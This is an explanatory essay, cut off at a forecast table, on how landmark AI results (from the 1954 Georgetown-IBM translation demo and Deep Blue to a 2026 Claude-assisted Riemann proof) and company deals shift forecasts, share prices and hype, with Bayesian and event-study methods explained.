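# How AI Demonstrations and Company Acquisitions Change Expectations About AI Progress

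## What expectations about AI are and how changes in them are measured

Expectations about artificial intelligence (AI) are beliefs about what machines can do today, what they will be able to do later, and when. Researchers, investors, governments and the public act on these beliefs when they choose a career, buy shares or draft a law. They base them partly on their own use of the technology and partly on prominent events, such as a machine beating a champion or a large company buying a small laboratory. Economists, sociologists and forecasters have each developed ways to study how much these events change expectations.

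The same event can look very different to different groups. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's AI system, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic researcher says Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026). The hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 160 years, limits how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from the expected average. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. By the next day, the proof had passed the checks of the organisations responsible for Lean.

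In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) described the proof as the moment when AI overtook people in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. Yates compared it to "Move 37", the move with which the Go program AlphaGo startled experts in 2016, but doubted that the theorem itself would change many lives. The proof also came earlier than forecasters had expected. Just before the announcement, the expected date for a proof on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts, was about 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

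Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) described social media users who feared, because of the news, that AI would next solve P versus NP and so break the encryption behind banking. The problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Only a "yes" with a practical method would threaten encryption, and most specialists expect the answer to be "no". *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that investors sold Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading the day before the announcement at an offer price of $83 and fell to $76 at one point on November 24.

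### Demonstrations, deals and four kinds of response

A *landmark demonstration* is a public result, such as a match, a test score, a product release or a proof, that many people treat as a sign of what AI can now do. In an *acquisition*, one company buys another. In a *hire-and-license deal*, a large company hires a start-up's staff and licenses or buys its technology without buying the company. Unlike a demonstration, which is direct evidence about a machine, a deal is evidence about the buyer, who may have seen unpublished work but may also just want to keep good engineers away from a rival.

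A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The choice of level matters a great deal because it is much easier to agree on whether AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis than on whether it has reached "human level".

Writers on AI often run together four things that an event can change:

- attention, or how much people notice and discuss AI;
- worry, or how much they fear its consequences;
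- belief about present ability;
- belief about future dates.

These can change separately. The users whom Raw Story described were clearly worried, but their posts don't show whether they had moved any forecast earlier. A mathematician could conclude from the proof that machines now surpass people at mathematics without changing a forecast about robots or office work. Someone who already believed that Claude could do such things might talk about the proof for a week without changing any belief. A share price is different again, because it depends on the profits that investors expect one company to make.

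### How far a result should move a belief

Bayes' theorem is the standard way to revise a probability on new evidence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone gives 20 percent credence (degree of belief) to the view that AI progress is fast and 80 percent to the view that it is slow. A laboratory then announces a result that had a probability of 0.6 if progress is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. Before the announcement, the probability of both fast progress and this result was 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the probability of both slow progress and this result was 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Only these two possibilities remain after the result, so credence in fast progress should rise to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.16), or about 43 percent.

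The update depends only on the ratio of 0.6 to 0.2, which multiplies the odds on fast progress by three, from 1:4 to 3:4. If the laboratory had tried and failed, the same rule would have cut the credence to 0.08 ÷ 0.72, or about 11 percent. The two possible credences, weighted by the probability of each outcome, average exactly 20 percent, so a person who expects the next demonstration to make them more optimistic on balance should already be more optimistic.

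A result that was certain on both views should therefore change nobody's credence, because the ratio is one and 20 percent stays 20 percent. A surprising result also gives no evidence about which view is right if its probability was the same on both, say 2 percent. When a result is nearly certain on both views, failure usually changes the credence more than success does. With probabilities of 0.98 and 0.94, for example, success raises the credence from 20 to 21 percent, while failure lowers it to 8 percent.

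The Riemann proof surprised forecasters. How much it should change a forecast of, for example, when machines will be able to do most jobs depends on the ratio between how likely the proof was if such machines are near and how likely it was if they are distant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the connection is strong because the methods should carry over to anything a computer can test conclusively, including improvements to AI itself. Someone who regards mathematics as a special case because a computer can check it would put the ratio closer to one. The two could have been equally surprised by the proof and still disagree about nearly everything it implies.

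The same arithmetic can be used to check market reactions. Within about a week, the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028, as implied by the price on a real-money prediction market, rose from 5 percent to more than 50. To justify that rise by itself, the news would have to be at least 19 times as likely if someone will resolve the question by then as if no one will. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, but he also thought that 5 percent had been too low. He had not known that the market existed until someone posted about it, so part of the rise may have come from people noticing the market and correcting an old price.

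Publicizing only successes weakens the evidence they provide. In the illustrative example, suppose that the laboratory tries five equally difficult problems, independently, and announces only that it has solved one. The probability of at least one success is 0.99 if progress is fast and 0.67 if it is slow. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.5, down from 3 for a single attempt, so an observer who knows about all five attempts should raise the probability of fast progress from 20 percent to 27 percent, rather than 43 percent. With ten attempts, it should rise only to 22 percent. Companies seldom publish their failures, so observers usually have to guess the number of attempts.

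This is why it matters who chose the target and when. Yudkowsky argues that people could dismiss earlier AI proofs as solutions to famous problems that happened to be easy for machines and were picked out afterwards, but that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. This answers the objection about picking problems afterwards fairly well, but it doesn't show how far mathematical skill predicts other skills.

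### Five instruments

Researchers infer expectations about AI mostly from expert surveys, forecasting panels, public polls, newspaper archives and share prices.

In an expert survey, pollsters ask AI researchers when machines will reach various levels of ability. The answers are explicit dates from people who know the field. But surveys are usually repeated a year or more apart, with many demonstrations in between, and the researchers who reply may differ from those who don't. The wording of a question alone can also shift the answers by decades, which is called a framing effect.

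Members of a forecasting panel put probabilities or dates on precisely worded events and can revise them at any time. Some panels recruit superforecasters, people with a strong measured record of predicting world events, while others, like Metaculus, are open to anyone. The panels' main weakness is outdated forecasts. Mowshowitz cautions that many participants do not update continuously, so the true expectation before the Riemann proof was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. A chart of such forecasts can exaggerate how suddenly people changed their minds, because a big event prompts them to enter revisions they had made privately months before.

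Public polls cover everyone else. They measure worry and familiarity well but dates much less well, because many respondents have never thought about when machines might do a given job, so they come up with an answer on the spot. Polls also miss changes in opinion that reverse before the next poll.

Newspaper archives are often the only continuous record for the decades before pollsters asked about AI. Researchers count articles and classify their tone, which measures attention and the language of journalists, but not what readers believed. Tone is also hard to interpret. *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (Intemann, 2022) criticises studies that compare how often reports mention a technology's benefits with how often they mention its risks, because the risks may be smaller or less likely and deserve less space. Counting what an article contains also misses distortion caused by what the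 journalist left out.

Share prices are available every trading day and come from people with money at stake. But they cover only publicly traded companies, and they can fall after good technical news. For example, a cheaper way to build AI might bring powerful systems closer while cutting the profits of companies that sell more expensive ones.

### Event studies of share prices

Shares rise and fall constantly for reasons unrelated to any given announcement. Financial economists deal with this through the *event study*, for which MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, is the usual reference. The method compares a share's return around an event with the return one would have expected without it. In its most common form, the calculation is:

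**abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

The *actual return* is the percentage change in the share's value on a given day, and the *market return* is the change in a broad index on the same day. *β* (beta) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. A share with a β of 1.5 tends to rise 1.5 percent when the market rises 1 percent. *α* (alpha) is the part of the share's average daily return that market movements do not explain. The analyst estimates both by fitting a straight line to the share's past returns, typically over about a year that ends before the event. *Market Reactions and Information Spillovers in Bank Mergers* (2025) applies this method to deals between Japanese banks and adds up the daily abnormal returns around the announcement to get a cumulative figure.

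As another example, suppose α is 0.02 percent and β is 1.5. On the day of a product launch, the market falls 3 percent and the share falls 2 percent. The expected return was 0.02 − 4.5 = −4.48 percent, so the abnormal return is +2.48 percent. Although the share lost value, it did much better than expected from its history.

The choice of date matters as much as the formula. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) defines the event date as the day the market first learns of the event and recommends the shortest possible window around it. If newspapers have discussed a takeover for weeks, share prices will move little on the day the companies sign, just as an expected result should not change anyone's expectations. This reasoning relies on the efficient-markets hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all available information, so only the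 unexpected part of an announcement can move them.

The method does not work for Anthropic in November 2026. An analyst estimates α and β from a stock's past returns, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only one day when Alpöge made his announcement. Any claim about how investors reacted to the proof therefore lacks a baseline.

### Why before and after are not enough

The textbook chapter *Event Studies* explains that even a well-measured abnormal return shows only how a price moved relative to a statistical benchmark, and that calling this movement an effect of the event requires further assumptions. Some studies do not make this distinction. *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025), for example, defines the normal return as the return that would have occurred without the event, although its formula can only estimate that return.

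The most important of these assumptions is that nothing else relevant happened at the same time. It does not hold in Anthropic's case. Tangermann mentions a market unsettled by a scandal around the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, fears about debt-funded data centres, competition from models that people can run on their own machines, and one fund manager's view that the shares were overpriced from the start. Nobody can tell how much of a fall of a few dollars was due to each of those causes and how much to a theorem about prime numbers. The fall was also temporary. By December 4, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), the shares stood about 45 percent above the offer price, so using that end date would show a rise instead of a fall.

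Averaging over many events can partly solve this problem, because unrelated news may cancel out. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) does this for 29 releases of leading AI models. Over the three trading days around a release, shares with high measured exposure to AI returned about 1.1 percentage points more than those with low exposure, after adjustment for the market. The gap was about 0.3 points for 36 releases by less prominent developers. Comparing the two groups is more informative than studying any single release, because general enthusiasm for AI would presumably have raised the shares around both kinds. But AI companies now release models so often that the periods studied around releases overlap. When a day falls in several of these periods, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) assumes that the effects of the releases add up. That would be wrong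 if, for example, two similar models released in one week impressed investors little more than one would.

Surveys and forecasts have the same problem over longer periods. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters still expected the Riemann proof in the 2040s, but they had moved to about 2035 before Alpöge announced anything. Comparing July with December would attribute to the proof a revision that began well before it. Beliefs and demonstrations may also have a common cause. If AI systems are improving, people will notice it at work, and the same improvement will produce landmark demonstrations, so beliefs and demonstrations will rise together even if nobody pays attention to the demonstrations. Better evidence comes from asking the same people the same questions shortly before and after an event, or from experiments that show a result only to randomly chosen participants. Both are rare for AI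 because the dates of landmark demonstrations are seldom public in advance.

### Promises that raise money, and the trouble with "hype"

Sociologists of technology study expectations as something people use, rather than as opinions that can be more or less accurate. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) propose studying how people invoke the future to gather resources, coordinate work and manage uncertainty, instead of trying to predict it. The central claim of this field, the *sociology of expectations*, is that promises about a technology attract money, people and policy support, and so affect how the technology develops.

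*Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) argues that innovators need allies before they have a working product, so they tell a story about the future and almost necessarily exaggerate it. Investors, regulators and patients who accept the story take on roles in it and come to depend on one another to fulfil them. As problems emerge, advocates have to promote the technology even harder to keep the alliance together, until the effort becomes too great and support collapses suddenly. Brown's main example is the transplantation of animal organs into people, which seemed imminent to British regulators in the 1990s. Then the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran almost overnight, as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed.

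AI fits this account well in some respects. *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence* (Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski, 2024) quotes the AI pioneer Bruce Buchanan, who called the field's history one of "fantasies, possibilities, demonstrations, and promises". The paper adds that the vagueness of the term "AI" makes these promises easier to believe, since audiences readily take a specialised success as a step towards general intelligence. On this view, a landmark demonstration is evidence about progress and also attracts funding for more, so a forecast of rapid progress may help to make itself true. The theory is weaker at explaining why some promises succeed and others fail. Brown and Michael themselves insist that a vision of the future is distinct from its effects, and that many past visions failed.

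In *Expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence*, a thesis based on historical documents and 25 interviews with British AI specialists, Galanos argues that enthusiasm for AI tends to move from one social group to another instead of fading. If so, a researcher who follows only one group may record a decline while total enthusiasm stays the same.

Most people would call an inflated promise *hype*, but scholars disagree about what the word means. Brown treats hype as part of how innovation works, with drawbacks but hard to do without. Intemann treats it as a fault in communication that exaggerates benefits, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides risks or invites conclusions the evidence does not support. She calls the corresponding exaggeration of dangers *alarmism*. Neither hype nor alarmism requires a false statement. In one of her examples, a newspaper article about a stem-cell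 trial focused on a stroke patient who could walk again. The article mentioned that the trial had only eighteen patients and had tested safety, not benefit, but a lay reader would still have concluded that the treatment worked. A report of one impressive AI result that omits the failed attempts can mislead in the same way.

Intemann argues that no purely empirical test can identify hype, because calling something hype depends on two value judgements. The first is about what the audience needs. For example, an expert panel reading a grant proposal can discount enthusiasm that would mislead a patient. The second is about how much evidence is enough, given the harm a mistake would do. Auch, in *Hype, Argumentation, and Scientific Dissemination*, likewise argues that calling something hype involves a judgement about whom to believe.

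A fair assessment of a promise about AI must also consider what the evidence supported when the promise was made. In 2024, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski judged talk of an imminent, disruptive breakthrough to be a broad exaggeration of the available facts, and expected gradual change. By 2026, a machine had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That does not refute them, since they were writing about upheaval in every area of life, but it would make the same judgement harder to defend today.

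Past expectations are difficult to reconstruct from memory. Brown and Michael note that people commonly redefine their earlier expectations to fit what happened, and forget the uncertainties on which the outcome once depended. An expert who now recalls expecting the Riemann proof may be sincere but mistaken. A forecast that gives a date, such as the 2035 forecast on Metaculus, is better evidence of what people expected.

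## Early demonstrations and the cuts that followed, 1954 to 1987

Researchers were predicting when AI advances would arrive before the field had a name. On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists a computer that translated Russian into English. Plumb (1954) reported in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, on the front page of The New York Times, that the computer's makers expected it to make translation "quick, accurate and easy" within a few years. Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the demonstration probably brought machine translation the most influential publicity it has ever had. For most people, it was also the first news of a computer doing anything but arithmetic.

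### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, had attended the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and left convinced. He thought a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. IBM supplied a programmer and its new 701 computer, and Paul Garvin, a linguist at the institute, worked out the language rules.

The system had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, which included word endings as well as stems. The rules relied on number tags that the team attached to dictionary entries. For example, the Russian *gyeneral mayor* reverses the word order of the English "major general". When the program reached *mayor*, it found tag 110, which made it look back for tag 21. It found that tag on *gyeneral* and printed the two words in reverse order. Another rule dealt with the preposition *o*, which can mean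 "about" or "of". A tag on *nauka* ("science") made the program choose "of" when *o* came next.

Dostert and Garvin chose the sentences themselves. Hutchins has pieced together 65 of them from several sources. Many are close variants of one another, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal", "Ammonite is prepared out of saltpeter" and "Gasoline is obtained out of crude oil". A smaller number were about law, politics or daily life, such as "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". Journalists preferred these because readers could judge them more easily than ones about chemistry. Only twelve sentences appeared in the press at the time, so newspaper readers saw little of the repetition.

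In IBM's press release, Dostert warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he predicted that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". Cuthbert Hurd of IBM promised a special translating machine in three to five years. Dostert told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which was 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary but only about 17 times its number of rules. Hutchins doesn't know how confident Dostert was in that guess. At least one forecast probably came from a journalist, since it appeared only in the New York Herald Tribune. The paper predicted that the machine would eventually understand "taxied" and "apron" correctly in a sentence about a woman who parks her plane and goes home to do housework.

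The newspapers all reported that the experiment used only 250 words and six rules. Many also repeated Dostert's description of it as a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. A week later, an editorial in the Christian Science Monitor pointed out that a language has several hundred thousand words. But readers could not see how much harder each added word would make the problem.

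In a prepared sample, the programmers need to resolve only the ambiguities they know are there. The Russian root *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", but in the demonstration the ending always showed which was meant. In other people's text, words appear in combinations that nobody has written a tag for, and some ambiguities don't depend on endings or neighbouring words at all. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, gives an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. City councilmen refused some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence or, in a second version, because "they" advocated revolution. French has different pronouns for men and women, so a translator has to decide who "they" are, which is possible only with knowledge of how politics works.

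The demonstration was weak evidence about the forecasts because the team had built the program to handle exactly the 60-odd sentences it translated. It was about as likely to succeed if it could never translate anything else as if it was a few years from translating whole books, so by Bayes' theorem its success gave little reason to favor either possibility. A page of Russian picked by an outsider that morning would have been a much better test. People who had never imagined that a computer could handle language did have some reason to change their minds about what was possible, but little reason to change their minds about when it would happen.

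### The ALPAC report of 1966

Dostert's deadline passed in 1959, but American agencies kept funding machine translation for several more years. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that in 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called the results "only mediocre" and suggested that computers would need some notion of meaning to do better. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA then sponsored the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a scientific panel, to investigate. It published its report, *Language and Machines* (National Research Council, 1966), in November 1966. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, the committee said there was "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that "none is in immediate prospect".

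Historians agree that the report devastated the field in the United States, but they disagree on how long the damage lasted. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, wrote that it ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, and that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". In *Machine Translation*, Hutchins put the gap at a decade. But the Air Force kept paying to develop Systran, a Russian–English system that had begun at Georgetown, according to Language Log's *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights*.

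The usual account of AI's history is a cycle in which researchers promise too much, fail to deliver and lose their funding in an "AI winter". ALPAC fits this account fairly well, because the researchers had given dates and the committee compared the field's promise with its output. But the 1954 demonstration may have contributed less to the rise in funding than its fame suggests, since a Defense Department official at the 1952 conference already expected his department to pay for such projects. The field also had few other sponsors. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the field's reliance on military money made it vulnerable once people questioned whether it could work.

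### Checkers, the perceptron and Herbert Simon's ten years

On February 24, 1956, American television showed a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. The program learned from its games, and Michie reports that it eventually played as well as a good county player, far better than Samuel himself. This helped discredit the idea that a computer can only return what its programmer put in.

In a well-known story, Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, arranged a showing of Arthur Samuel's checkers program for shareholders and predicted that it would raise IBM's share price by fifteen points. Jonathan Schaeffer writes that it did, in a 1997 book quoted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. If so, this would be a very early case of investors reacting to an AI demonstration. However, Schaeffer gives no starting price, no dates for the rise and no comparison with the rest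 of the market, so nobody can calculate an abnormal return from his account.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early network of simulated neurons, at a university laboratory with funding from the US Navy. When the Navy presented it to the press in July 1958, The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to eventually walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. The computer it demonstrated had learned to distinguish cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Funding for neural networks dwindled only after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in which they proved limits on what simple networks can do.

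Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made the period's best-known predictions in a talk in 1957. Within ten years, he said, a computer would be the world's chess champion, would prove an important new mathematical theorem and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The dates on which these came true are:

- **Chess:** IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion on May 11, 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.
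- **Mathematics:** the date depends on what counts as important, but a computer had certainly done this by November 2026, when Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, 59 years after Simon's deadline.
- **Music:** no date is possible, because Simon did not say which critics had to approve or how many.

Simon was right that machines could do all three things, but wrong about when. Muehlhauser argues that later writers have exaggerated Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which their relative advantage was greatest, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This makes his prediction about employment less extreme, but his claim about what machines would be technically able to do by 1980 was still badly wrong.

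Some famous predictions may never have been made. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald", and researchers at the laboratory Darrach had visited said he described robot demonstrations that never took place. Minsky had, however, written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

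Other forecasters changed their dates. The mathematician and former codebreaker I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved his forecast back sixteen years, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

### What computer scientists expected in 1972

Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, published the earliest known survey of expert timelines in Nature in February 1973. The survey, conducted in 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at the adult human level. Michie printed the answers only as a graph, but *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) gave them as a table. By Muehlhauser's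 reading of the table, 27 percent of respondents chose 20 years or less, 32 percent between 20 and 50 years, and 42 percent more than 50.

These answers are much more cautious than Simon's or Minsky's. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, put the median answer at fifty years, or 2022, which was further off than in almost all the surveys that followed up to 2015. She warned that the poll seems to have offered only about five possible answers, so someone expecting 35 years might have rounded up to 50. Even so, the 63 respondents outnumber all the other forecasts from before 1980 in the main collection of AI predictions, and most respondents did not expect human-level machines soon.

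Michie also reported answers to a question about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the rest "substantial" and a few "overwhelming", which shows that people could expect long timelines and still worry seriously in 1972, as they can now. Most respondents nevertheless expected success in the field to enhance human culture rather than cause it to wither.

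AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that little is known about the poll's method, including whether Michie ran it himself. The poll also can't show whether demonstrations had once made the typical researcher more optimistic, because nobody had asked the same question in the 1950s or 1960s. The outspoken founders may always have been more optimistic than most researchers.

### Lighthill and the disputed winter of the 1970s

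In the same year as the poll, Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. In the *Lighthill Report* (1972), he offered a lay person's view of AI after two months of reading its literature. He approved of work on factory automation and of computer models that helped explain the brain, but rejected the more ambitious research that tried to join the two into a general science of machine intelligence. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities.

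Disappointed expectations of AI were probably not the main reason the Council asked for Lighthill's opinion. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the Council had steered the apparently independent report from the start, and Haigh goes further, writing that its specific purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) also mentions a strong steer, but leaves open how much it influenced Lighthill. Agar adds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he might have reached the same verdict unprompted. Disappointed expectations did give him good arguments, because AI researchers had presented narrow results as steps towards general intelligence.

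In the United States, most of the money came from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which had supported a few favoured laboratories without asking for specific results. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work that lacked a direct military purpose. Haigh traces the law to Vietnam-era fears that the armed forces had too much power over university research, which were unrelated to AI's progress.

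Haigh also disputes that AI shrank in these years. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers, a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, when the AI winter was supposedly at its worst. The parent association grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes".

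Membership figures measure interest, not funding, and Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories with large military contracts may have suffered. Members of those laboratories later wrote most of the memoirs, which may be why the story of a general winter took hold. Experts did become more cautious, however. Muehlhauser concludes from several histories that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard human-level intelligence would be to achieve. Michie's poll supports this conclusion, and Lighthill's report can't explain the respondents' caution because the Council published it after the poll.

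### Expert systems, the Fifth Generation and 1987

The next wave of enthusiasm began with programs that did useful work. An *expert system* applies rules that its builders have collected by interviewing specialists. The best-known example, XCON, turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into manufacturing plans. It started with 480 rules. DEC reported that XCON and a companion program cut its costs by over $40 million a year. Unlike the 1954 translation, this result came from daily use on orders that the programmers had not chosen.

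In 1981, Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM, 2024) describes how Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, campaigned to present the plan as a threat, warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested massively. Governments raised their spending in response to the plan, before Japan had demonstrated anything. The United States sponsored an industrial research consortium, Britain launched the Alvey programme, and Europe launched ESPRIT. In 1983, DARPA returned to AI on a large scale with its Strategic Computing Initiative.

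The boom seems to have raised expectations of profit much more than expectations of human-level AI. Muehlhauser notes that a later search for published forecasts found only three individual predictions of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power. Even enthusiastic business articles warned of disappointment. In 1982, Patrick Winston, the head of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that he feared "romantic expectations" would lead to a letdown, "as happened before".

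AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" near the peak of the boom. At a conference panel in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which military vehicles failed to drive themselves, Japan gave up, every start-up collapsed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He called this unlikely. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned its flagship autonomous land vehicle, and companies were losing interest in expert systems. In a count of English-language texts that Haigh cites, references to artificial intelligence had fallen by 2010 to less than a third of their 1980s peak.

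Inflated promises explain more of this downturn than of the one in the 1970s. DARPA had justified its programme to Congress on the assumption that existing methods were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware. That assumption proved false for vehicles, but the programme shrank even though its work on speech recognition went well. Haigh also blames federal budget cuts and a decision by DARPA's leaders to move computer research towards high-performance numerical work.

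Private customers left because expert systems cost too much to maintain. Companies that had bought them to spend less on experts had to hire new experts to keep the rules up to date. By 1989, DEC needed 59 technical staff for its own expert systems.

Haigh's comparison with relational databases, which store information in linked tables, is the best argument that hype was not enough to cause the AI market's collapse. Databases also began with bold and disputed claims, impressive prototypes and start-ups with close ties to universities. But they worked well enough for ordinary companies to run, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses by selling them. Both technologies were exaggerated, so exaggeration alone can't explain why only one market collapsed. It may still have made the fall steeper by drawing in buyers who would otherwise have waited. AI funding in South Korea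 rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the fall was not worldwide.

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested two popular theories using a database of 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. The predictions did not support the theory that people expect AI just before their own deaths, in time to save them, since only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. There was more support for the theory that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions by supposed experts, 21 (34 percent) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 (39 percent) by supposed non-experts.

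Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, but this finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published data had no column for who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, acknowledged the error and credited the open data for its discovery. Armstrong then supplied Grace with new figures, which separate AI researchers from those working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with the breadth of human ability:

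| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although these percentages are based on small numbers. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, perhaps because people who expect quick success are more likely to choose that work. Every group except the last favored dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

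Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and suggested that newer forecasts might share the same biases. This comparison is weakened because the failed group could not include the longest forecasts. By 2012, a forecast from 1970 could have failed only if it named a date within 42 years. The database is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the predictions in a cleaned version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, or one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

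The cleaned version offers some support for the early years' reputation for optimism. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that all six of its predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, the median for the whole dataset. The probability of this happening by chance is 1.6 percent. But these were public statements, and when AI Impacts compared such statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. Michie's survey respondents also gave later dates than the founders of the field.

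## Deep Blue, Watson and thirty years of newspaper coverage

AI researchers had made the world chess championship a target decades before a machine beat the champion. In May 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games in New York. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the next three were draws. In the last game Kasparov made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after 19 moves.

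Deep Blue worked mainly by search. It generated its possible moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies and so on, scored the resulting positions numerically, and chose the move that led to the best score if both sides played well. A chess position offers about 40 moves, so looking four plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) produces more than 2.5 million positions. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that the machine examined roughly 200 million positions a second. Even at that speed, it could have checked every possibility only about six plies ahead in the three minutes a player has, on average, for each move.

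To search further ahead, the program used shortcuts. One of them, alpha-beta, drops a line of play as soon as it is certain to be worse than one the program has already found. Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would become chess champion, and Toshinori Munakata estimated that these shortcuts cut the choices at each ply to four or five (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997, *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*). If every extra ply multiplies the work by four or five, doubling a machine's speed lets it search at most half a ply deeper. IBM had only doubled Deep Blue's speed since Kasparov beat an earlier version in February 1996, yet the grandmasters who watched both matches thought it played much better. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement came from chess knowledge, such as scoring a bishop differently depending on how the pawns stand. IBM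 had hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work on this full time.

### Who expected the result

Experts had disagreed about computer chess for years. At a conference in 1984, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel could not agree whether a machine would ever beat the best human player. The mood changed in 1989, after two programs from Carnegie Mellon University beat respected grandmasters. Several forecasts survive from before the match:

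| Year made | Forecaster | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | David Levy, extending the trend in programs' ratings | 1994 |
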